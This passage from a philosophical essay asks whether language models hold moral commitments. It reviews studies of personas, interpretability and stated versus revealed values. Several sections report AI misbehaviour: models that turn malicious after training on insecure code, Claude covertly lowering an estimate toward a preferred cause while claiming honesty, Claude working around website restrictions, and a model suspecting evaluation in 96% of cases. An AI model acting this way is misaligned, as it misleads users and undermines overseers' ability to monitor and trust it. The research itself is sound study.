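He also relies on the argument that language models are "stochastic parrots", which combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this argument, citing an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. A second program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or none, with an error rate of 1.7%. So a model that has only learned to predict text may still represent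 what the text is about. But representing a board is different from wanting to win, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### Lu's three conditions

Shang Lu agrees with Dogkas about current models but thinks future ones could be different. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes three conditions for a system to have its own ethics rather than its designers'. It must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes working out what principles to adopt as well as applying principles it has been given. It must have moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right by the principles it has worked out. And it must be capable of moral reflection, which means examining its principles and revising them when they conflict. Lu defines all three by what they do, and doesn't require consciousness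 or feelings.

Lu thinks it will be reasonable to credit a system with its own ethics when external rules and training no longer best explain its moral behaviour. Lu compares this to how people described two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers credited brute-force search and rules that people had designed. After AlphaGo found new strategies in Go, which professional players studied and copied, people began to say that it understood the game.

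According to Lu, current language models meet none of the conditions. They produce moral verdicts by predicting the next word, refuse harmful requests because of constraints that developers imposed, and change in response to rewards rather than criticism of their own principles. The point about prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of Lu's account, on which a system's capacities matter rather than the process behind them, because predicting the next word is a process. Applying the first and third conditions as Lu states them would mean giving a model principles that conflict in some new case and seeing whether it could work out a revision and defend it. The fact that the principles first came from outside also can't matter too much, since Ana got many of hers from her parents.

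Passing such a test might still not be enough, because a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, call this the facsimile problem and recommend tests designed to expose imitation. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) thinks the opacity of language models makes older criteria for artificial moral agents obsolete. Brophy proposes ten functional criteria instead, including sensitivity to context.

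*AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes mental states in general more readily than Lu does. It argues that, on a wide range of theories, systems like language agents, which are programs built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires. On one such theory, these states are just dispositions to behave and process information in certain ways. A theory that requires a human-like internal constitution may exclude these systems. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that any system has moral commitments, because an agent could want to book a flight and have no moral view about eating meat.

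Lu also thinks that familiar versions of expressivism fit machines badly, because a system could have the three moral capacities without emotions or desires. This is a problem for Ayer. Gibbard's version looks better suited, since he compares moral judgements to plans and Lu describes a moral intention as a plan-like state that needs no feelings. But Gibbard thinks these are largely plans to feel guilt and resentment. If a machine can't have those feelings, an expressivist would have to explain what makes its plans about meat moral plans rather than ordinary plans about menus.

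### The Assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work on the Claude models at the AI company Anthropic, suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model's moral commitments belong to a character. To predict the text of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and believe. The first stage of training therefore produces something like an author with a large repertoire of characters. The second stage selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute values to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. On this view, disapproval of factory farming belongs to the Assistant, just as contempt for mercy belongs to a tyrant in a play and not to the actor.

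Their best evidence concerns the side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models also began to produce statements about wanting to harm people. This makes more sense if the training changed which character the model portrays than if it only affected how the model writes code, since someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious. The effect disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because complying with such a request is no sign of malice.

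A reply can suit the character and still be false about the system. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending business and promised a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. The promise may have suited the character of a friendly shopkeeper, but the model could not wear a blazer or deliver anything in person.

A more serious worry is that something other than the character may determine what the system does. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing pictures. In one, the language model is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In the other, the model is more like an operating system, and the Assistant is a person in a simulation running on it. If the first picture is right, Ana could infer little about how the system will behave from the Assistant's disapproval of factory farming, even if that disapproval were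 sincere. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the character explains the system's behaviour.

Out-of-character replies can also be difficult to recognise. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model answered no and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues explain this as a bad performance of the Assistant, like an actor's when the stage directions are contradictory. Their explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but if a chatbot condemned factory farming and then praised it, we would need independent evidence to tell whether this was a bad performance of a character who disapproves or a good performance of one who has no settled view.

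There may also be more than one character. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the entities people talk to are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where "quasi" leaves open whether the beliefs and desires are real. In the abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that such an entity is tied to the memory of a particular conversation and isn't the model in general. If so, Ana's chatbot and Ben's could have opposite commitments even though they run on the same model. Neither would be unfaithful, but a commitment that exists only within one conversation is hardly a lasting attitude.

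### Dispositions across conversations

A language model's lasting moral commitments would have to show up across many conversations. The dispositional account that helped with half-committed people suggests looking for a cluster of tendencies, such as condemning factory farming when asked about it, mentioning it when planning a menu and objecting to a bad argument for it.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) describes a method for finding such clusters, but applies it only to factual beliefs. In one of the paper's three settings, models judged whether patients should be tested for kidney disease. The researchers asked for 16 different outputs about each of 500 cases, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers about a case and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable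 models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

One could do the same for morals by asking a model about meat in 16 ways and checking whether a single degree of disapproval predicts its answers. There is some reason to expect these answers to be less stable. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotional framing can reverse up to 20% of models' yes-or-no moral judgements, with smaller effects in more capable models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models adapted their moral justifications to who the user appeared to be. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint.

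These findings are weaker evidence against a model's having moral commitments than they may seem. Most of the people in the Swedish park also accepted a reversed answer, and they presumably have some commitments. A model's ability to argue for the other side is weak evidence too, because a debating champion can do the same. The model's behaviour when nobody has asked it to take a side matters more. But most requests to a chatbot hint at what the user would like to hear, so a tester has to decide which ones count as asking.

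Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change as it works through a problem. They let a model reason for a while, then made several copies of it and questioned each one separately. The results suggest it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one run of the model instead of to the model as a whole, which is close to what Chalmers says about conversations.

### Looking inside

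Researchers might be able to find a model's commitments directly. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of 14 models that produce moral verdicts. They used pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", each followed by "is morally", and measured how much more probability each model gave to 14 approving words, such as "good", than to 14 disapproving ones.

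They then examined the models' attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. While a model was processing the phrase about mocking, the researchers replaced the output of one head with its output from the phrase about comforting. If the verdict became more favourable, that head had helped produce the verdict. They identified ten heads in each model this way.

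Next they tested whether these heads are specific to morality. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated new pairs of phrases, and the researchers kept 227 pairs. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved other norms, such as prudence or etiquette, and 40 involved no judgement of conduct. One etiquette pair, for example, contrasts greeting one's host at a party with avoiding the host. The ten heads contributed equally to moral verdicts and verdicts about other norms (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly less to moral ones (0.90) when the prompt left out the word "morally". Disabling the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase, and the reduction was at least as large for other norms as for morals. On 400 scenarios written by other researchers, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and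 unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

The models could still distinguish moral norms from other norms. When they completed "is a matter of", their most probable next word matched the human raters' classification 81 to 92% of the time. The researchers also interfered with the information that a matter is moral in eight models, which weakened the moral verdict by 2 to 11% in seven of them.

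The same mechanism seems to produce the answer "wrong" for both cruelty and bad manners. If Gibbard is right that moral judgements differ from other judgements in their connection with guilt and resentment, nothing in these results corresponds to that difference. But the results don't show that the models lack moral commitments. Liga and colleagues point out that some psychologists also regard human moral judgement as one use of a general capacity for evaluation.

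In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that models can confuse different kinds of value. They took 17 actions, from very good to very bad, and described each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, while those of one model, Qwen2.5 7B, had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave a low grammar rating to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. In a second test, the sentences mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and models had to rate economic value. The same model's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings of the action's morality, but at most 0.30 with the object's price.

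The researchers also identified a direction in the models' internal activity that separates good deeds from bad ones. When they reversed the activity along this direction, Qwen2.5 7B got worse at moral ratings but better at judging prices. The correlation between its price judgements and the true values rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so moral information had been interfering with its economic judgement. The overlap between moral and economic information was already present in models that had completed only the first stage of training. Large commercial models didn't show the confusion in their answers, though some smaller ones did.

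Even the confused models' ratings of morality correlated with people's at above 0.9, which is evidence that the models represent what people consider wrong. But Ana's uncle can also recognise new kinds of tax fraud as wrong without caring. According to the news site The Decoder, Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept inside a model, such as "bridge", from finding an attitude, such as wanting to win. Liga's and Cho's teams found something like the concepts of good and bad. A commitment would be an attitude, and finding one would require showing that the same internal state also guides what the model does.

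Liga and colleagues showed models the two phrases as options A and B and had them complete "I choose Option", so that the answer contained no word like "good" or "wrong". The models usually chose the better option. But disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets of ten in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and seven for the other pairs. In the remaining models, other components may contribute more to choices than to verdicts. A verdict could then misrepresent what guides the model's choices, a possibility the faithfulness standard requires. However, these models were small and were completing sentences, not holding conversations.

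We should also be cautious about classifying an internal state, even when it guides behaviour. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) asks whether language models have states that function like pleasant or unpleasant feelings. It points out that these states might be closer to desires or belong to a kind of their own, and that a model could have systematically false beliefs about feelings it doesn't have. A model could likewise falsely believe that it has moral commitments. If so, "I think factory farming is wrong" would be a mistake about the model itself, however consistently the model said it.

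### Compliance and self-description

A developer's written specification is much easier to examine than the inside of a model. Anthropic calls Claude's specification its constitution. If a model's commitments are whatever such a document prescribes, a reply is faithful when the document supports it. This resembles the standard of following from accepted principles, except that it is the developer who accepted the principles. Lu would call these principles the designers' ethics.

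Suppose the developer rewrites the document but doesn't retrain the model. The chatbot still gives Ana the same reply for the same reasons, but it no longer agrees with the document. Because the chatbot itself hasn't changed, it would be odd to say that it has become unfaithful to its own commitments, though it has stopped complying with its developer's instructions.

Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character, which training then draws out, so the document helps make Claude what it is. A model may well acquire commitments this way, just as a person may acquire them through a strict upbringing. But finding out whether it has acquired them requires looking at the model.

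Comparing what a model says with its specification therefore tests whether it complies, while comparing it with the model's own dispositions tests whether it describes itself accurately. (For an expressivist, "Factory farming is wrong" isn't strictly a self-description, but adding "I think" gives Ana a reason to treat it as one.) Both tests can be factual, although if the specification tells a model to be "fair" or "decent", the tester has to decide what is fair or decent.

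The tests can give opposite results. Suppose the document requires the chatbot to stay neutral about meat. When Ana asks for its opinion, it says it has none. Yet whenever she asks for a recipe without mentioning meat, it suggests lentils, and when she asks for help with a speech in praise of steak, it writes a half-hearted one. Its answer was correct by the developer's standard but probably false as a description of its own dispositions. To answer more accurately, the chatbot would have had to report a leaning against meat, which would have broken the developer's rule.

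## Testing a model's stated values against its choices

If a chatbot says it has no opinion about eating meat but keeps suggesting meatless meals, its suggestions are evidence against its claim. Researchers test for such mismatches by asking a language model which values matter more to it, giving it situations in which those values conflict, and checking whether its choices fit its answers.

A model's stated values are what it says it values when asked, and its revealed values are those that best explain its choices when it has to act. The distinction comes from economics, marketing and the social sciences. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), what people say they prefer tends to reflect their ideals or what sounds respectable, while constraints and trade-offs shape their choices.

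### From two rankings to one number

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, applied the test to 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, drawn from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. To get a model's stated ranking, they asked it to choose between the values in every pair, using five wordings of the question.

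To get the model's revealed ranking, the researchers had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI that monitors other systems discovers that a scientist AI is overstating how well an experimental medicine works. Reporting this upholds truthfulness, but terminally sick children will die without the medicine. If the model chooses to report it, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers used these wins and losses to rate each value, much as chess organisations rate players, and ranked the values by rating.

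Suppose Ana tries this on her chatbot with only five values.

| Value | Stated rank | Rank in choices | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Loyalty | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation, a common way to compare two rankings, is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is this sum and n is the number of values. Here it is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and tends to be near 0 for unrelated ones.

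A correlation of 0.8 is less impressive when there are only five values. A chatbot that chose at random would do at least this well about one time in fifteen, because 8 of the 120 possible orders are this close or closer to the stated one. The correlation also gives both swaps in the table equal weight. Ana might not care whether her chatbot puts loyalty above privacy, but one that puts kindness above honesty may tell her comforting lies.

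### How well each ranking agrees with itself

Chiu and colleagues found that the correlation between stated and revealed rankings of 16 values was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked and first in their choices. It is safer to say that the stated rankings didn't predict the revealed ones than that the models did the opposite of what they said. Two random rankings of 16 values would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 nearly a quarter of the time.

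We need to know how consistently each ranking repeats before we attribute a low correlation to a difference in values. If Ana's chatbot gave a different stated ranking every time she asked, its choices couldn't match all of them. Suppose that two rounds of questions produce stated rankings with a correlation of 0.6, and two rounds of dilemmas produce revealed rankings with a correlation of 0.9. By a standard formula for unreliable measurements, even a perfect match between the underlying values would then produce a correlation of only about √(0.6 × 0.9), or 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.7 would be close to the highest we could expect. If both rankings had repeated perfectly, the same 0.7 would be evidence of a real difference between the stated and revealed values.

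Chiu and colleagues measured consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude's stated values scored 0.55 across the five wordings, and its revealed values scored 0.76 across five common contexts, such as healthcare. The figures for GPT-4o were 0.63 and 0.69. The formula requires slightly different quantities, but these figures suggest that inconsistency would roughly reduce a perfect match to about 0.65, not below zero, so it doesn't explain most of the gap.

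The questions and the dilemmas may measure different things. Ana could sincerely rank privacy below saving lives and still refuse to read a colleague's email to settle a bet. Asking her to rank the two in the abstract leaves out how much of each is at stake, which a dilemma has to specify. A choice also may not show which value motivated it. The researchers used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label the values each action supported, and people who checked 150 of the dilemmas mostly agreed with the labels. But the model being tested might leave a private file unopened because opening it is illegal, and this would still be counted as favouring privacy.

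### Letting a model say "it depends"

If someone asked Ana whether honesty or kindness matters more, she would probably say that it depends. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, suspected that forcing models to pick one value produces arbitrary answers, so they repeated the test with 24 models and let them say that two values were equal or that the answer depended on the situation. The models gave these neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about their stated values.

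The researchers left neutral answers out and ranked the values using only the decisive ones. Across models, the ranking then correlated much more strongly with forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained.

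The higher figure is encouraging, but its meaning is narrower than the original's. It shows that when a model states a preference between two values, its choices tend to follow that preference. A model that can decline to answer will also contradict itself less often. The figure excludes the pairs on which the model declined, and those may be the ones a user most wants to know about.

Mahajan and colleagues then gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking, and for the Claude models it consistently made the match worse, which suggests that the models had not simply been losing track of their values. A ranked list of 16 values may be a poor guide to a dilemma, even for someone who accepts the list.

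### How large the gap is

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested values one at a time. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as work in India. In each setting they asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. This gave 7,392 comparisons for each model. A model's answer conflicted with its choice in 14 to 19% of these comparisons.

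The paper puts more weight on the F1 score, which here measures how well a model's answers and choices agree about which values it *rejects*. The models scored from 0.179 to 0.564 out of 1. They endorsed most of the values, so a model could score low even if its answers and choices agreed on most comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo had by far the lowest score, yet its answers and choices agreed about 81% of the time. In nearly all the conflicts, it answered that it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it.

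That 81% overstates how well the models' statements predicted their choices, however, because some agreement would occur by chance. If a model endorsed three-quarters of the values when asked and three-quarters in its choices, with no connection between the two, its statements and choices would still agree in 62.5% of cases. The models' statements did predict their choices better than chance would.

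Some of the conflicts can also be interpreted more charitably. In a scenario about work in India, one model's answer disagreed with the value "social power", but the model then chose an action in which someone makes decisions for their team, delegates tasks and ensures that everyone meets deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as endorsing dominance over others, though most managers would consider it part of their job.

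People's answers and choices don't match very well either. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, then had them make choices in situations based on Reddit posts asking for advice about such things as work, money and relationships. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. A model whose choices depart from its stated values may therefore be only a little less consistent than its users.

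The ten models differed from one another much less than the people did. The correlation between any two models' patterns of choice was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The choices therefore probably reveal little about any particular model, and may reflect what developers generally train models to recommend.

Rewording the questionnaire changed the models' answers more than rewording the situations changed their choices (an average variation of 9.3% against 2.5%). Chiu and colleagues also found revealed values to be more consistent than stated ones. So a model's earlier choices probably predict its later ones better than its account of its values does.

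In the 2024 paper *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes and colleagues found a gap between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements, which they called "moral hypocrisy". *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* repeats the term. It fits someone who ignores a coin toss and then rates her own fairness highly, but a gap between two sets of answers doesn't show that a model wants to seem better than it is.

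### Choices that change with the circumstances

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) examined how easily a model's moral choices change. In one of their scenarios, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers wrote variations that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of one's own family. They put each scenario to 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options so that neither would affect the result.

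In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The variations made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had kept to the rule most strictly shifted about as much as the others.

This could be a commitment with an exception rather than instability. Ana, for example, might think that lying is usually wrong but permissible to protect her brother. Many people think that we owe more to family than to strangers, and the 132 people who took a smaller version of the survey moved 12 points towards breaking the rule when the victims were relatives. To check whether a model has such an exception, a tester would have to ask it whether it matters who the victims are, and not just whether killing is wrong. If the model answered that family makes no difference and then treated relatives differently, its choices would conflict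 with its stated values.

Choices that change when nothing relevant has changed are more worrying. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 openly available models the same moral questions in six languages and found that their verdicts differed substantially between languages. On another set of dilemmas, for which native speakers of each language had supplied the answers, the models scored 0.75 out of 1 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. A model that condemns an act in English and permits it in Hindi might have different values in the two languages, or it might just be worse at Hindi.

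Contradictions can also appear when a model reasons within a single moral theory. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small models to reason as utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, as deontologists, who judge them by rules, or as virtue ethicists, who look to the agent's character. The models answered three versions of each question. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from other AI models, and checked them for contradictions. The share of answer pairs that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

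If a correct answer is one that follows from accepted principles, and those principles are consistent, at least one answer in a contradictory pair should be incorrect. But the 78% is the worst result, not a typical one, and the versions of a question introduced slightly different moral tensions, so a utilitarian can answer two of them differently without contradicting herself. Translating answers into logic can also remove a qualification, such as "usually", that would have made them compatible.

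### Preferences that don't motivate

A commitment is a practical attitude, so it should affect more than what a person says she prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The choices were orderly enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest.

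The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate texts from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was chosen as the best. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer. These judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

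The models did better work when explicitly asked to make an effort, and judges preferred that work 77% of the time. Consequences also affected their work. When success would fund something harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40% of the time. The researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this result may reflect a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than each model's own ranking.

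Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in such choices aren't evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. This seems right, but the result doesn't show that the preferences are unreal. A conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another will translate equally well for both. If Ana were paid to translate a steakhouse menu, we wouldn't expect her objection to meat to make her translation worse.

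Other experiments suggest that models' values can affect their work even when they shouldn't. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models which leisure activities they preferred and, in separate conversations, had them pick at random between two activities for an undecided user. The GPT and Gemini models, and some of the Claude models, tended to pick the activities that matched their stated preferences. In a more exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, unlike the writers and translators in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

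A mismatch can also arise because a model plans badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) rules out this explanation by comparing preferences and choices only in the final round of each game the models played, when there are no later moves to think about. The models' choices still differed from those predicted by the preferences they had expressed outside the game, most consistently about the money they would get for themselves.

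### Whether models can describe themselves

A model's stated values are partly predictions about itself. If Ana's chatbot says it values animal welfare above tradition, she will expect it to choose accordingly, but it may be wrong about how it will choose, even if it isn't trying to mislead her.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models simple choices, such as between two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them. Each time, the model had to name the feature that had mattered most. The researchers also worked out from hundreds of earlier decisions how much weight the model gave each feature. These weights predicted 80% of its new choices, but it named the feature that was most influential according to the weights only 61% of the time.

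This is still well above what random guessing among four features would give. When the researchers included an irrelevant feature, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never named it. The calculated weights got a fifth of the choices wrong, so they may sometimes have indicated the wrong reason too. Freedman and Toni conclude that models have limited access to what drives their decisions, which is also true of people who defend an answer they didn't give.

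Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, looked at more serious trade-offs. Models read descriptions of patients and chose whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also asked the models how likely the illness was. From these answers and the decisions, they inferred how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm or a delay. They also asked each model to state these trade-offs itself. The table gives the share of decisions that fit the inferred trade-offs and the share that fit the stated ones.

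| Model | Trade-offs the model reported | Trade-offs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred trade-offs have an advantage over the stated ones, because the researchers calculated them from the same decisions that both were meant to fit. Even so, the models described themselves poorly, all exaggerating how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm. Perhaps they were repeating what doctors say about missed illnesses, which would be a reasonable answer to a medical question but wouldn't accurately describe the models' own decisions.

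Calling such an answer a lie would imply that the model knew it was false, and these results do not show that. If a model cannot reliably find out what trade-offs it makes, its report is more like Ana's sincere but mistaken belief that she rarely eats meat.

The behaviour in *Value Leakage*'s giraffe experiment is harder to excuse. A user asks how many spots there are on all the giraffes in the world and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a certain number, and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then went down to 48 million, which it said was its honest answer regardless of how the user had framed the question. It then lowered its estimate to 41 million and finally to 36 million. A Qwen model in the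 same position openly reasoned that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

Someone who reads Claude's reasoning can see the number change, but she will be misled if she trusts Claude's assurances. Betley and colleagues call the influence covert for that reason, and it can be covert without any intention to deceive. A man who wants to buy a car can likewise lower his estimate of its running costs until the car seems affordable, and believe each figure as he reaches it.

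Models can sometimes describe their own dispositions, even ones that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and other researchers trained models on examples of risky choices that were never labelled as risky. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models said they were inclined to take risks. But the later results don't justify assuming that a model can do this for every disposition.

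### Outside the laboratory

Researchers designed the tasks in all these experiments. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead examined the values that Claude expresses in real conversations. These are closer to what users care about, but Chiu and colleagues point out that the user's framing and the social context affect what a model expresses. A chatbot that praises thrift to someone planning a budget may be adapting to the user. Users also rarely ask a model to rank its values before giving it a task, so there is often no stated ranking to compare with its choices.

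Incident reports provide another kind of evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. If a model says that it respects restrictions, such behaviour is evidence against that claim, though the model might also have misunderstood the restriction or given too much weight to finishing its task.

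A rank correlation could easily miss such behaviour. A model that respected restrictions in 2,990 of 3,000 dilemmas and ignored them in the other 10 might still have a revealed ranking identical to its stated one. For many purposes, those 10 choices would matter more than all the rest. Laboratory results may also be too favourable because models often suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

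### What a match shows

Suppose a model says it values its user's profits above other people's lives, and chooses accordingly in every dilemma. Its two rankings are identical, so it gets a perfect score, even though its values, like those of Gibbard's Caligula, are consistent but horrible. A match is evidence that the model describes its values accurately, at least in situations like those in the test, but not that the values are good.

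A match also does not show that the model chose for the reasons one would expect. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89% of 500 moral questions. But when asked which principles, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises, lay behind a verdict that an act was wrong, models and people often chose different ones. On everyday moral questions, the overlap between a model's principles and a person's was 0.35, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap between two people was only 0.42, though, so people who agree that something is wrong often disagree about why.

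The same thing can happen when a tester compares a model's statements with its choices. Ana's chatbot might say that it cares about animals and always suggest lentils, but suggest them because they are cheap. Its stated and revealed values would match until she asked for a recipe in a country where lamb was cheaper. To find out which value explains the chatbot's choices, a tester has to vary the price and the animal separately.

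### What a mismatch shows

Suppose the chatbot says that animal welfare matters more than tradition, and then suggests roast goose for Christmas. Ana may think it has misdescribed itself, but she should first rule out some less interesting explanations.

The mismatch may come from the wording of the question. If Ana had asked about "family traditions" instead of "tradition", the chatbot might have ranked them higher, so she should ask in several ways. The chatbot may also be playing a role, perhaps because a supermarket has instructed it to promote geese, and she could try again without those instructions. Or it may be unable to identify how a value applies. When Huang and colleagues told four models which value to follow, the models picked the right action 89% of the time, so some mismatches probably occur because a model doesn't identify what its stated value requires. Ana can check for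 this by asking which dish would be better for animals.

The value itself may also be unstable. If the chatbot suggests goose half the time and nut roast the other half in response to the same request, it may have no settled ranking of tradition and animal welfare. In that case, its mistake was to state a ranking at all, and "it depends" would have been a better answer.

If the chatbot keeps ranking animal welfare first, knows which dish is better for animals, has no instructions about geese and still nearly always suggests goose, then its stated values describe its dispositions poorly. It may have failed to live up to a commitment, or it may never have had one. Ben faced the same question about Ana's lamb, but it is harder to answer about a chatbot because there is usually no regret to look for and no evidence that it is trying to avoid the next temptation.

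### Why use the test anyway

Despite these problems, the test is worth keeping because most people who rely on a model have no better one. They can't inspect its internal workings, and its account of itself may be wrong, but they can watch what it chooses. There is also evidence that this works. Chiu and colleagues found that a model's revealed values predicted both risky choices in their own dilemmas and its behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour.

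The method that Smolin and Wilder used for factual beliefs partly solves the problem of wording, because it doesn't depend on any single answer. For the most capable models, its predictions were accurate even for a subject and a way of posing the decision that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to develop it. These models were also much less likely to act against their stated beliefs, for example by giving an event a 60% chance of happening and then turning down a bet worth taking at those odds. Nobody has shown the same consistency for values. Still, when Mahajan and colleagues let models decline to rank values but required them to choose in the dilemmas, the more capable models' rankings matched their choices better, so the test may become more informative as models improve.

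Like the other factual standards, the test is also useful to people who disagree about what matters. One hospital might worry most about missed illnesses and another about needless treatment. Both would want to know that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning described priorities that fitted only a quarter of its decisions.
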